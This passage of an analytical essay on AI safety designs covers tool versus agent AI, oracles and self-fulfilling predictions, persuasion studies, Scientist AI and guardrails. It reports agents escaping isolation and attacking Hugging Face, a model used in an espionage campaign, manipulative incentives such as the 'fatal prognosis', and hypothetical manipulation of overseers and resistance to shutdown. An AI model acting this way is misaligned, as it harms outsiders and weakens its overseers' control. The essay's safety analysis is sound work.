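At Minab, somebody presumably had the authority to call off the strike. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take power, and how no one person might be able to prevent it. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company that needs workers has to pay them. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, these institutions would need people less.

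Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with AI systems, a newspaper its reporters and a ministry most of its officials, and every system follows its instructions. Each manager could reverse the decision, but the bank would then have higher costs than its rivals, and the ministry would no longer have anyone who knew how to do the work. As more organisations replace their staff, strikes become less effective. Automated companies can also use their profits to lobby for looser rules on automation, so the economic change affects politics too.

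The argument rests on reasoning about institutions, and there is little direct evidence that AI is already having this effect. People might keep control through their votes and their ownership of companies. But both depend on institutions that would have less and less need to respond to them, so these safeguards could erode too. Whether they would depends on politics as much as on AI.

Testing a single system can't reveal this danger, because each system may be capable, obedient and directed by a decent person. An assessor can still ask whether the organisation using a system could overrule it or manage without it in a year's time. A ministry that keeps enough trained staff to take over the system's work directs the system in a sense that a ministry dependent on its supplier does not.

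### When anyone can download the model

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it further to remove its refusals. In practice, the developer no longer helps direct that copy, because it can't monitor it, close an account or recall the file. Anthropic could not have responded to the espionage campaign as it did if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

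For an open-weight model, an assessor should therefore assume that the worst plausible director will obtain it. A closed model gives more protection, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, a comparable model would be available to download by about November. It may take longer, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. Even so, restricting who can use a closed model mostly gives defenders time to repair software before everyone has similar tools.

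Open weights reduce one of the dangers that Forethought describes, because a small group can't have exclusive access to something that everyone can download. Forethought recommends sharing powerful systems with several independent bodies, which is much narrower than publishing them. A legislature or a court could then check what a government was doing with AI, without every criminal group getting a copy. Choosing those bodies would be difficult, since the people in power would want to make the choice.

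### Obedience and refusal

Making agents more obedient would help only in cases where they go beyond their instructions. An agent that strictly obeyed its instructions would not have attacked Hugging Face, but Claude was already too obedient in the espionage campaign. A model that refused more often might have hindered those attackers, though it might also have refused to help the security staff who were trying to keep them out.

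The table sets out the likely effects.

| Situation | Stricter obedience | More willingness to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile outsider | Gives attackers more help | Gives them less, unless they deceive the system |
| Hijacked system | Helps whoever has taken control, unless the owner's rules take priority | May block suspicious orders |
| Powerful lawful director | Removes a check on bad orders | Keeps a check until the director replaces or retrains the system |
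| System acting on its own | Keeps it within its instructions | Relies more on its judgement, which may be bad |
| No director in any useful sense | Changes little | Changes little |

How far a system should refuse depends on what a mistaken refusal would cost. Let q be the chance that an order is seriously harmful, r the share of such orders that the system refuses, and H the harm each would do. Let e be the chance that it wrongly refuses a legitimate order, and D the damage that this does. When harmful orders are rare, refusal reduces harm overall if

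q × r × H > e × D.

Suppose one order in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and the system refuses 90% of harmful orders but also one legitimate order in 1,000. Refusal is then worthwhile if obeying a harmful order does more than about 111 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one. A chat assistant easily meets this condition, because a wrong refusal usually just annoys someone. An agent deciding whether to obey a shutdown command may not, because a wrong refusal could start a loss of control.

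This suggests letting a system refuse to take part in something harmful but never letting it resist correction. A military system, for example, could refuse to fire on a crowd but still allow its operators to switch it off. That would avoid the worst of the trade-off, but it wouldn't stop a determined director from replacing the system with one that would comply. Stopping work can also cause harm, as when an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records.

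Forethought recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Such rules are clearer than a general instruction to be good, but they are weakest against a leader who can influence the law. In another of its scenarios, a popular president insists that government systems put presidential orders first, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. Forethought also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy such systems from several suppliers. These measures leave the decision to refuse with people, so the systems don't need much judgement of their own. But they work only if those people are independent of one another, which they may not be if one leader appoints them all.

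## Whether a system that only gives advice is safe

One way to leave decisions with people is to build an AI system that can only give advice, which people can then ignore. The drug-design program and the chat assistant already work roughly this way, so their makers could offer this as a reason not to worry. People have argued since 2011 about whether it is a good reason.

### Karnofsky's route planner

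The idea of a tool AI developed in a phone call and emails between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who feared that AI could kill everyone (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). They disagreed about the value of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which was trying to work out how to make a superhuman AI "friendly" before anyone built one.

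Karnofsky imagined a version of Google Maps that could plan anything, and sketched it as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user, with its likely consequences.

In symbols, the program looks for the action A that maximises

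U(f(A, D)),

where D is the data, f predicts what the action would lead to and U scores the result. An agent would find the best action in the same way. The difference comes only at the end, when an agent carries out the action and a tool displays it.

In a public critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, reproduced in part in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argued that a general AI that only displayed its recommendations would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Misleading the driver would serve no purpose, because the program isn't designed to get anyone to take the route. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation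 from the action in nearly all existing software, and that wherever they could, they could choose to have the program display its result instead of acting on it. With a general AI run this way, people could examine a plan, ask about its effects and correct the scoring rule before anybody acted.

He expected the objection that such a system would have to act to gather data. He answered that it would treat its data as fixed. If more data would help, it could recommend collecting some and explain how.

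He told Tallinn that a tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, though he thought it would be safe with well-meaning users who let others keep them in check. His argument is therefore about loss of control and does not show that a tool would be safe from misuse.

Tallinn replied that somebody could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool what to do and then did it. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe. Developers now build coding agents in much this way, with software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and asks for the next step. Karnofsky was right that recommending an action can be separated from carrying it out, but combining the two again has turned out to be easy, and many developers now do it.

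Tallinn also worried about the prediction step, which he called "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. He asked what would stop a system from causing harm while it was still working on a hard question, such as by taking over more computers. Karnofsky saw prediction as a calculation like any other, with no way of interfering in the world. The July 2026 intrusion suggests that Tallinn was right to worry, because the agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still working out how to get an answer accepted. A rule that limits a system to giving advice therefore has to cover what the system does before it answers. A chat assistant that can run code or use websites while preparing its reply is only partly a tool.

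### What the sketch leaves out

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that the short program hides nearly all the difficulty in four parts that nobody knew how to write: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world well enough to predict the results of an action, searching for good plans, and explaining the chosen plan.

The search is hard because no program can try every possible action. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out exactly what any series of moves will do, but it still took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner for real-world problems would have to take shortcuts, and its recommendations would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. Two planners with the same goal could recommend very different things, so a user who knew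 only the goal could not predict either one's advice.

People may be unable to follow an advice-only system's explanation of its advice. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue moved a pawn, for example, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as intended.

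This objection is more serious for some kinds of advice than for others. Scientists can make a protein that an AI system suggests, test it on cells and stop if it fails, so they don't have to understand why it should work. Nobody can run a small trial of a plan to reorganise a country's banks overnight. An assessor should ask whether people can test the advice on a small scale before they depend on it, as well as whether they can understand it.

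The obvious remedy is to require plans that people understand, but Yudkowsky thought this would cause a new problem. "Inform the user" sounds harmless in English. To write it as an objective for a program, a designer has to score each explanation by what it does to the reader. The program would then choose the message m that makes the gap between

B(m) and W(m)

as small as possible, where B(m) is what the user believes after reading the message and W(m) is what actually happens afterwards. The message affects both. The program can close the gap by correcting the user's beliefs, or by giving the user a false belief that then comes true. Either way it is choosing words for their effect on a person, which makes it much more like an agent than a map.

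### The fatal prognosis

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the reader Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that there is no cure and that death is certain and close. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

A milder version with numbers shows how an ordinary scoring rule could favour such an answer. Suppose the patient has a 70% chance of surviving for five years with treatment. The designers penalise the system by the square of its error, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. If it honestly states 70%, its average penalty is

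0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Now suppose it states 5%, and the patient despairs, refuses treatment and then does have only a 5% chance. The average penalty falls to 0.0475, less than a quarter as much, because a nearly certain death is easier to predict than a doubtful survival. The system can have this incentive without any ill will toward the patient, as long as it can foresee the reaction and its designers score it on what happens to people who have read its answers.

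Changing the objective changes how the system fails. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accuracy, the system may tell a lie that leads the patient to the right treatment. If they reward the patient's happiness, it may talk the patient into taking drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that a tool need not choose its explanations by their effects. A fixed routine could print the plan and answer questions about it without scoring the reader's reaction. This deals with the fatal prognosis, since such a routine would never select words because they cause despair. Yudkowsky replied that the routine would still need a way to select which effects to mention. Suppose there are two ways to get a grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A routine with no information that people value music might leave that out, but one that listed every effect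 would never finish. This difficulty is real, but it concerns accidental omission rather than deception, and the user can at least ask what would happen to the music collection.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong sided with Yudkowsky on most points. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he pointed out that an effective plan would probably consist of obscure steps, such as funding a particular laboratory or emailing a particular politician, so people would have to judge it by its summary. If the designers defined a good summary as one that people would later agree was good, the best-scoring plan might be one that altered people's minds until they agreed.

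He did conclude that a tool would be slightly safer than an agent. If a tool proposed a plan to kill people one after another, the people carrying it out would stop after the first death or two. The only harmful plans that could succeed would then be ones nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

According to comments on Armstrong's post, the dispute depends on how a designer scores a plan. The score can reflect what would happen if people followed the plan, or what happens because people see it. Google Maps scores a route as if the driver will take it, so being tempting doesn't raise a route's score. If the score depends on what people do after seeing the plan, a tempting plan has an advantage. Karnofsky's argument works for systems that score plans the way Google Maps does, and an assessor can ask a developer how it scores its system's plans.

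### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can cause trouble even if it only makes predictions. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers will rush to withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it had forecast a quiet week, that might have come true as well. Both forecasts would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy does not favor the one that saves the bank.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied systems that can only answer questions, which they call oracles, and found considerable difficulties even with these. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that people who ask about future dangers want a warning that proves false because somebody acts on it, the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

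Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring only the answers that nobody reads. After the system answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases the operators switch the system off with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

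where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and S measures how well the answer o matches the true value F. A hidden answer can't influence anybody, and an answer that people read earns nothing. The system therefore has no reason to manipulate its readers, and does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by mapping which events can affect the reward, since nothing that happens after people read an answer can do so.

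Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. So if a company would have earned 6 and the published prediction was 6, it earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

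If the same network had learned from published predictions, it could have reached zero error there too, by predicting 10.5 for this company. The profit would then have been 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, as predicted, and the forecast itself would have raised the profit by 75%.

The remedy has two drawbacks. The first is that the answer describes a world in which nobody received it. That is ideal for a flood warning, because officials want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but less helpful to an investor who wants to know what the company will really earn. The second is that the system learns slowly, because it learns only from the hidden answers. If the device hides one answer in 100, the system must answer 50,000 questions to get 500 it can learn from.

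The method also works only for questions whose answers a machine can score later. To find out whether a medical treatment works, someone would have to try it even when the system's answer is hidden. People also can't ask a second system the same question when the first system's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second's answer. These conditions exclude most of what people ask chat assistants.

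Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered limiting a system to a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. A one-word answer leaves little room for manipulation, but a "yes" when someone asks whether a share price will rise may still push the price up. Splitting a long answer between several systems is also risky. Two systems that can each send 32 harmless messages can together send 1,024 combinations, some of which may be harmful. People would have to check each part before asking for the next.

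### Language models fit neither picture

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both discussing a program that scores possible actions and picks the best. Developers instead train a language model to predict text and then to give helpful answers. It has no list of scored plans that a programmer could print out. The model also writes any explanation of its answer, so no fixed display routine ensures that the explanation is accurate. These differences remove much of the protection Karnofsky expected.

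They had also disagreed about how easy it would be to understand an advanced system's reasoning. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps makes its reasoning clear to people even though its raw calculations would mean nothing to them. Yudkowsky cited instead the program that won a million-dollar contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it recommended anything. Language models have turned out to be much more like the Netflix program, in that it is hard to find out why they give a particular answer.

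Other parts of Yudkowsky's case look weaker now. Chat assistants can usually infer what people want, and one asked about the burning house would very probably recognize that the music mattered. Developers also don't have to give them an explicit goal of changing the user's beliefs. An assessor would need evidence that a model had acquired that goal before treating it as the schemer in the fatal prognosis.

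Training can still push a model in that direction. Developers who reward highly rated answers are rewarding whatever pleases the raters, whether or not it is true, which is close to Armstrong's worry about summaries. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test for self-fulfilling predictions. The tester tells a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model kept naming experiments with unusually predictable results, it might be selecting answers that it could make come true.

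### How far words can move people

People in the 2012 debate assumed that a clever enough system could talk people into things. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models do this, comparing them with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again.

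The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

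The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and done paid research, and who could win up to £1,000. They then received about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at a human pace and length. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come largely from the number of factual claims it can make, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was wrong.

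The AI also got people to give more money to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, and after four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. Because the researchers told the models to persuade, the study measures whether the models can persuade people, not whether they would do so without being told. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a similar ability in experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard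 campaign advertisements.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they haven't. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version was supposed to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, and at most once in a conversation.

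The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's views vary). A single openly persuasive conversation with other participants moved their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the secret campaign, which could easily have been chance, and by 21 points in the open conversation.

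The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive version had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% still never saw a mention. Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, and a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. If the campaign affected only the 60% who saw a mention, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

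In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had been told to be positive about it. These discussions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. A slanted adviser can therefore have a considerable effect when people ask it about the subject it is slanted on.

This matters for catastrophic risk because a system might manipulate an engineer who decides whether to remove its restrictions. That engineer could consult the system about its own safety every day, which would give it many chances to persuade them. But nobody in these experiments had to make a sacrifice or break a rule, and persuading a professional to ignore the rules would be much harder than producing a 13-point shift on a policy question. Colleagues who had not spoken to the system might also object. The results make manipulation by an adviser more plausible,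 but they don't show that a current model could cause a disaster this way.

Warnings may help, depending on what they tell people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew that a chatbot was intended to persuade them, even though 95.7% of its claims met the study's standard for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which only labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference. A useful warning therefore has to come from somebody who knows the system's aim. A company secretly steering its customers would not provide one, and a developer might not know that its model had picked up such an aim in training.

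### What a limit to advice changes

The table gives the likely effect of an advice-only limit on the main dangers.

| Danger | Effect of the limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The system attacks or alters other computers itself | Removed | It must also be unable to do so while preparing an answer |
| A few people run a very large operation | Reduced | People have to carry out the steps themselves |
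| The system recommends a harmful plan by mistake | Reduced | People can check the plan, or stop partway |
| The system manipulates the people it advises | Remains | The effect depends on how much they discuss the subject with it |
| A prediction makes itself come true | Remains | Scoring only hidden answers removes the incentive, for a few kinds of question |
| The system gives correct help to someone who means harm | Remains | The person must be able to do the rest |
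| People can no longer manage without the system | Remains | Advice can replace expertise as easily as action can |

Strictly limiting the systems to giving advice would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion and the false police tip, since both required a system that could send things to other people's computers. It would have slowed but not stopped the spies who used Claude Code, since they would still have had its advice but would have had to do the work themselves.

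It would have made no difference to the drug-design program, and perhaps none at Minab, where Maven may already have been only an adviser.

How much limiting a system to advice reduces mistakes depends on how carefully people read the advice. Someone who pastes every command from a chat assistant into a computer without reading it is acting as Tallinn's master program, only more slowly. Suppose users catch 90% of a system's harmful suggestions at first, then come to trust it and catch only 50%. They now let through five times as many, although the system hasn't changed. An assessor can measure this decline by planting known errors in the advice during an exercise, counting how many the real users notice, and repeating the exercise a few months later.

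Advice can also be too slow or too expensive to be worth having, which gives people a reason to let the system act on its own.

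## Whether a safer design can stay useful and stay in use

People may switch from a system that only gives advice to one that can also act. Several researchers would leave out something other than the ability to act, such as the system's goals or only the last degree of its autonomy. These designs can succeed only if leaving that part out removes much of the danger and customers are willing to do without it.

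### Separate services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes developing advanced AI without relying on a single all-purpose agent. Most studies of very advanced AI had pictured something like a mind that pursues goals. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts instead from the fact that AI developers build services that perform tasks. He expects these services to multiply until together they can do almost any job, including developing new services. Some would be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

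Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service could survey the river, another propose designs, a third calculate the loads and a fourth estimate the cost. People would choose between the options at each stage. No service would have the whole project as its goal, and one could check another's work. Each could still use broad knowledge. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, a task that benefits from wide knowledge of the world but ends when the text is translated.

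Drexler doesn't think separate services are safe in themselves. He warns that they could empower people who mean harm and make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and he wants more research on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also had separate tasks, but they began working together once they found a way to exchange messages. They were built to be persistent, unlike Drexler's services, so this is only partial evidence against him. But an assessor looking at a set of separate services should find out what those services can send one another.

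### An AI scientist without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building AI without goals. They think a system must have intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness to be a dangerous agent, so removing any one of them should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities. They restrict both its goals and its affordances in case one restriction fails.

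The design has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to theories that are simple. The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T),

where X is the question with its context, Y a possible answer, D the data and T a theory. The sum runs over all the theories.

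Suppose someone asks whether releasing a new chemical would poison a river, and there are three plausible theories of how it behaves. The most likely theory has a weight of 50% and implies a 1% chance of poisoning. The second has a weight of 30% and implies a 2% chance, and the third has a weight of 20% and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is 9.1%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report 1% and miss most of the risk.

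Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to improve the approximation and so make the system safer. They expect it to make agents less safe, because an agent would get better at whatever it is pursuing.

Scientist AI would also treat "someone wrote that X is true" and "X is true" as separate statements. A language model trained to continue human text learns what people would say, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote the text, and the truth of X would be only one possible reason.

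Such a system could help scientists by working out which experiment would best distinguish between the competing theories, leaving people to carry it out. Scientist AI could also guard an agent. It would estimate the chance that each action the agent proposed was harmful under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if the chance was too high. With a limit of 5%, it would stop an agent from releasing the chemical. Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards, so its builders would have to keep pace with the leading companies.

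### How the goals could come back

The simplest way to turn Scientist AI into an agent is to put it in a loop like Tallinn's "master" program, which carries out each answer and then asks for the next. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say technical measures alone can't prevent it. They would add guards, security around the system, and laws.

They also describe ways in which agency could return without anybody intending it:

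- If developers rewarded the system for being accurate over the long term, it could do well by making the world more predictable. They would therefore train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after it answered.
- The system might be free to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. Users could avoid this by asking about a world in which nobody sees the answer, much as Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed.
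- A question might assume something impossible. The probability is then zero divided by zero, so any answer counts as correct. The guard would reject such questions.
- A request for a plan might produce the same plans that a goal-seeking agent would choose, with the same dangerous intermediate steps.
- A theory might fit the data and also contain hidden instructions.

Bengio and colleagues answer the last worry by pointing out that hidden instructions make a theory longer. Each extra bit of length halves the theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate hidden goal would need many more than ten. This is a good reason to expect such theories to be outweighed in an ideal calculation. It is less reassuring about a neural network that only approximates the calculation, and they call for more research on that case.

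### Avoiding the dangerous combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* suggests that an AI system can be highly autonomous, general or intelligent, as long as it isn't all three. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopted the idea, and the 2026 edition kept it. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous, but it isn't general or intelligent. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but according to the consensus there is little risk of losing control of it, because it can only drive.

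This rule is useful for loss of control but poor for other dangers. The drug-design program passes easily because it is narrow and doesn't act, but it can still propose poisons. A faulty update sent to a million self-driving cars at once could kill many people, even though each car's AI is narrow.

The three limits also differ in how easily somebody can undo them. A chat assistant is general and fairly intelligent, so its safety depends on low autonomy, which a programmer can undo in an afternoon by connecting it to tools. Developers can limit generality by removing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, but the 2026 edition says that methods for removing hazardous abilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Limiting intelligence may reduce usefulness to customers the least, because people often ask chat assistants for simple facts and summaries, which don't require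 the most capable model.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would give up much less, ruling out only systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They reviewed how companies, researchers and journalists describe agents, and compared the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. They accept that an agent becomes more helpful as it needs less guidance, but conclude that handing over more control increases the risks to people. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) builds on their analysis, citing research suggesting that people's own sense of agency falls as systems become more autonomous. Both are position papers, and neither measures how often agents at each level of autonomy cause accidents.

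The rule's wording about limits allows a coding agent that runs its programs inside a sealed test environment. If the seal fails, the agent is running code beyond its limits, even though nobody decided to make it fully autonomous. OpenAI's isolation failed in this way in July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote the paper. A ban on building fully autonomous agents would therefore have to include a test of whether the limits hold.

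The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What it leaves out | How it could come back |
|---|---|---|
| Separate services | One agent in charge of everything | Somebody connects the services, or they start to coordinate |
| Scientist AI | Goals, and nearly all means of acting | A user carries out its answers in a loop |
| Limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence | A high level of at least one of the three | A customer adds tools or retrains the model |
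| No full autonomy | Running its own code beyond set limits | The limits fail |

### What developers had built by late 2026

Narrow services are common, and companies sell many agents that ask for approval. Scientist AI is at a much earlier stage. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from donors. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guard for other companies' systems. The article comes from a book celebrating Canadian ideas, so the date it gives may be too optimistic.

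LawZero has published a mathematical case for the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with a guard checking its answers, the chance that it would cause a given serious harm is above a set limit. They show that under certain assumptions

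P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that meet the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each group, and training could raise that share no more than a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

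They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly and consistently. If a disaster required 20 separate underestimates, each with an independent one in ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But the errors may share a cause. One mistaken belief, for example that a certain kind of software is harmless, could produce all 20. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

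The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hidden instructions in the text the system reads, several predictors working together, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Hidden instructions matter a great deal for a guard, because an agent could include misleading text with the action it wants approved. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but they don't yet have a finished method for it.

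Researchers have tested other guards that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, with mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on predictions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and settings. Blocking could also leave more tasks unfinished, and it cost much more to run. Scientist AI, which was not among the guards tested, might predict better, but it would also have to justify its cost.

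Simpler guards did better, but they work only for requirements that somebody can state exactly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested fixed rules, written in ordinary code, that block any action that breaks them. Without the rules, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The rules made such violations impossible without making the agents less useful. A programmer can write a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid", but "don't harm outsiders" would need a judgement about each case.

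*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the approaches, with a Scientist AI forecasting what an action might do and partly independent checks alongside it. If an agent were about to install a software patch, for example, the forecast would be one input to the decision. This seems sensible while nobody knows how good the forecasts will be.

### Human review as the bottleneck

Even if a safer design works, people may not keep using it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from the 2010s with later additions, the independent writer Gwern argues that agents will beat tools in the market. People want a task done, and good advice on how to do it is only a substitute. As machines improve, the person who checks and carries out their suggestions also becomes the slowest part of the process.

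Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human review, an hour in all. If the machine work becomes ten times faster, it takes 5 minutes. The whole task then takes 15 minutes with review, four times as fast as before, or 5 minutes without review, twelve times as fast.

In general, if the machine work takes M minutes, the review takes H minutes and the machine becomes k times faster, the gain with review is

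(M + H) / (M/k + H).

This can never exceed (M + H)/H, which is six in the example, however large k is. The temptation to drop the review therefore grows as the machine gets faster.

| Machine speed | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 21 times |

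A manager who refuses to drop the review for a 20% gain might reconsider if dropping it made the task 21 times faster. So an assessor who finds that a company reviews everything today can't assume that it still will after the next upgrade.

Gwern gives high-speed share trading as an example. If human oversight accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, and its competitors will beat it. Firms therefore keep people out of most decisions, and when the software goes wrong, staff may struggle to find the fault before losses mount.

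He also argues that human review can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Chess is a poor guide to safety reviews, though. The player and the computer have the same goal, winning the game, so a better computer leaves the player with less to add. A safety reviewer looks for harm that the system may not be trying to avoid. Even if an agent became far better than its reviewer at getting into computers, the reviewer would still be useful for noticing that a computer belonged to somebody else.

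The calculation also assumes that people review everything. If they checked only the riskiest tenth of tasks, the average review would take 1 minute per task instead of 10. With the faster machine, the average task would take 6 minutes, a tenfold gain, which is most of what the company could get by dropping review. An automatic guard could be a good way to pick out the risky tenth, but if it missed half of the harmful actions, nobody would review that half.

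### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's second objection is that tools will be less intelligent than agents, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next, how long to think and which experiment to run. He also argues that an agent can do at least as well as a tool if it learns when acting doesn't help, because it can then choose to only answer.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses at which a substance becomes toxic. The chemist needs about 1,000 tests if they must all be chosen in advance, but ten are enough if each can depend on the last result, because each one halves the remaining range.

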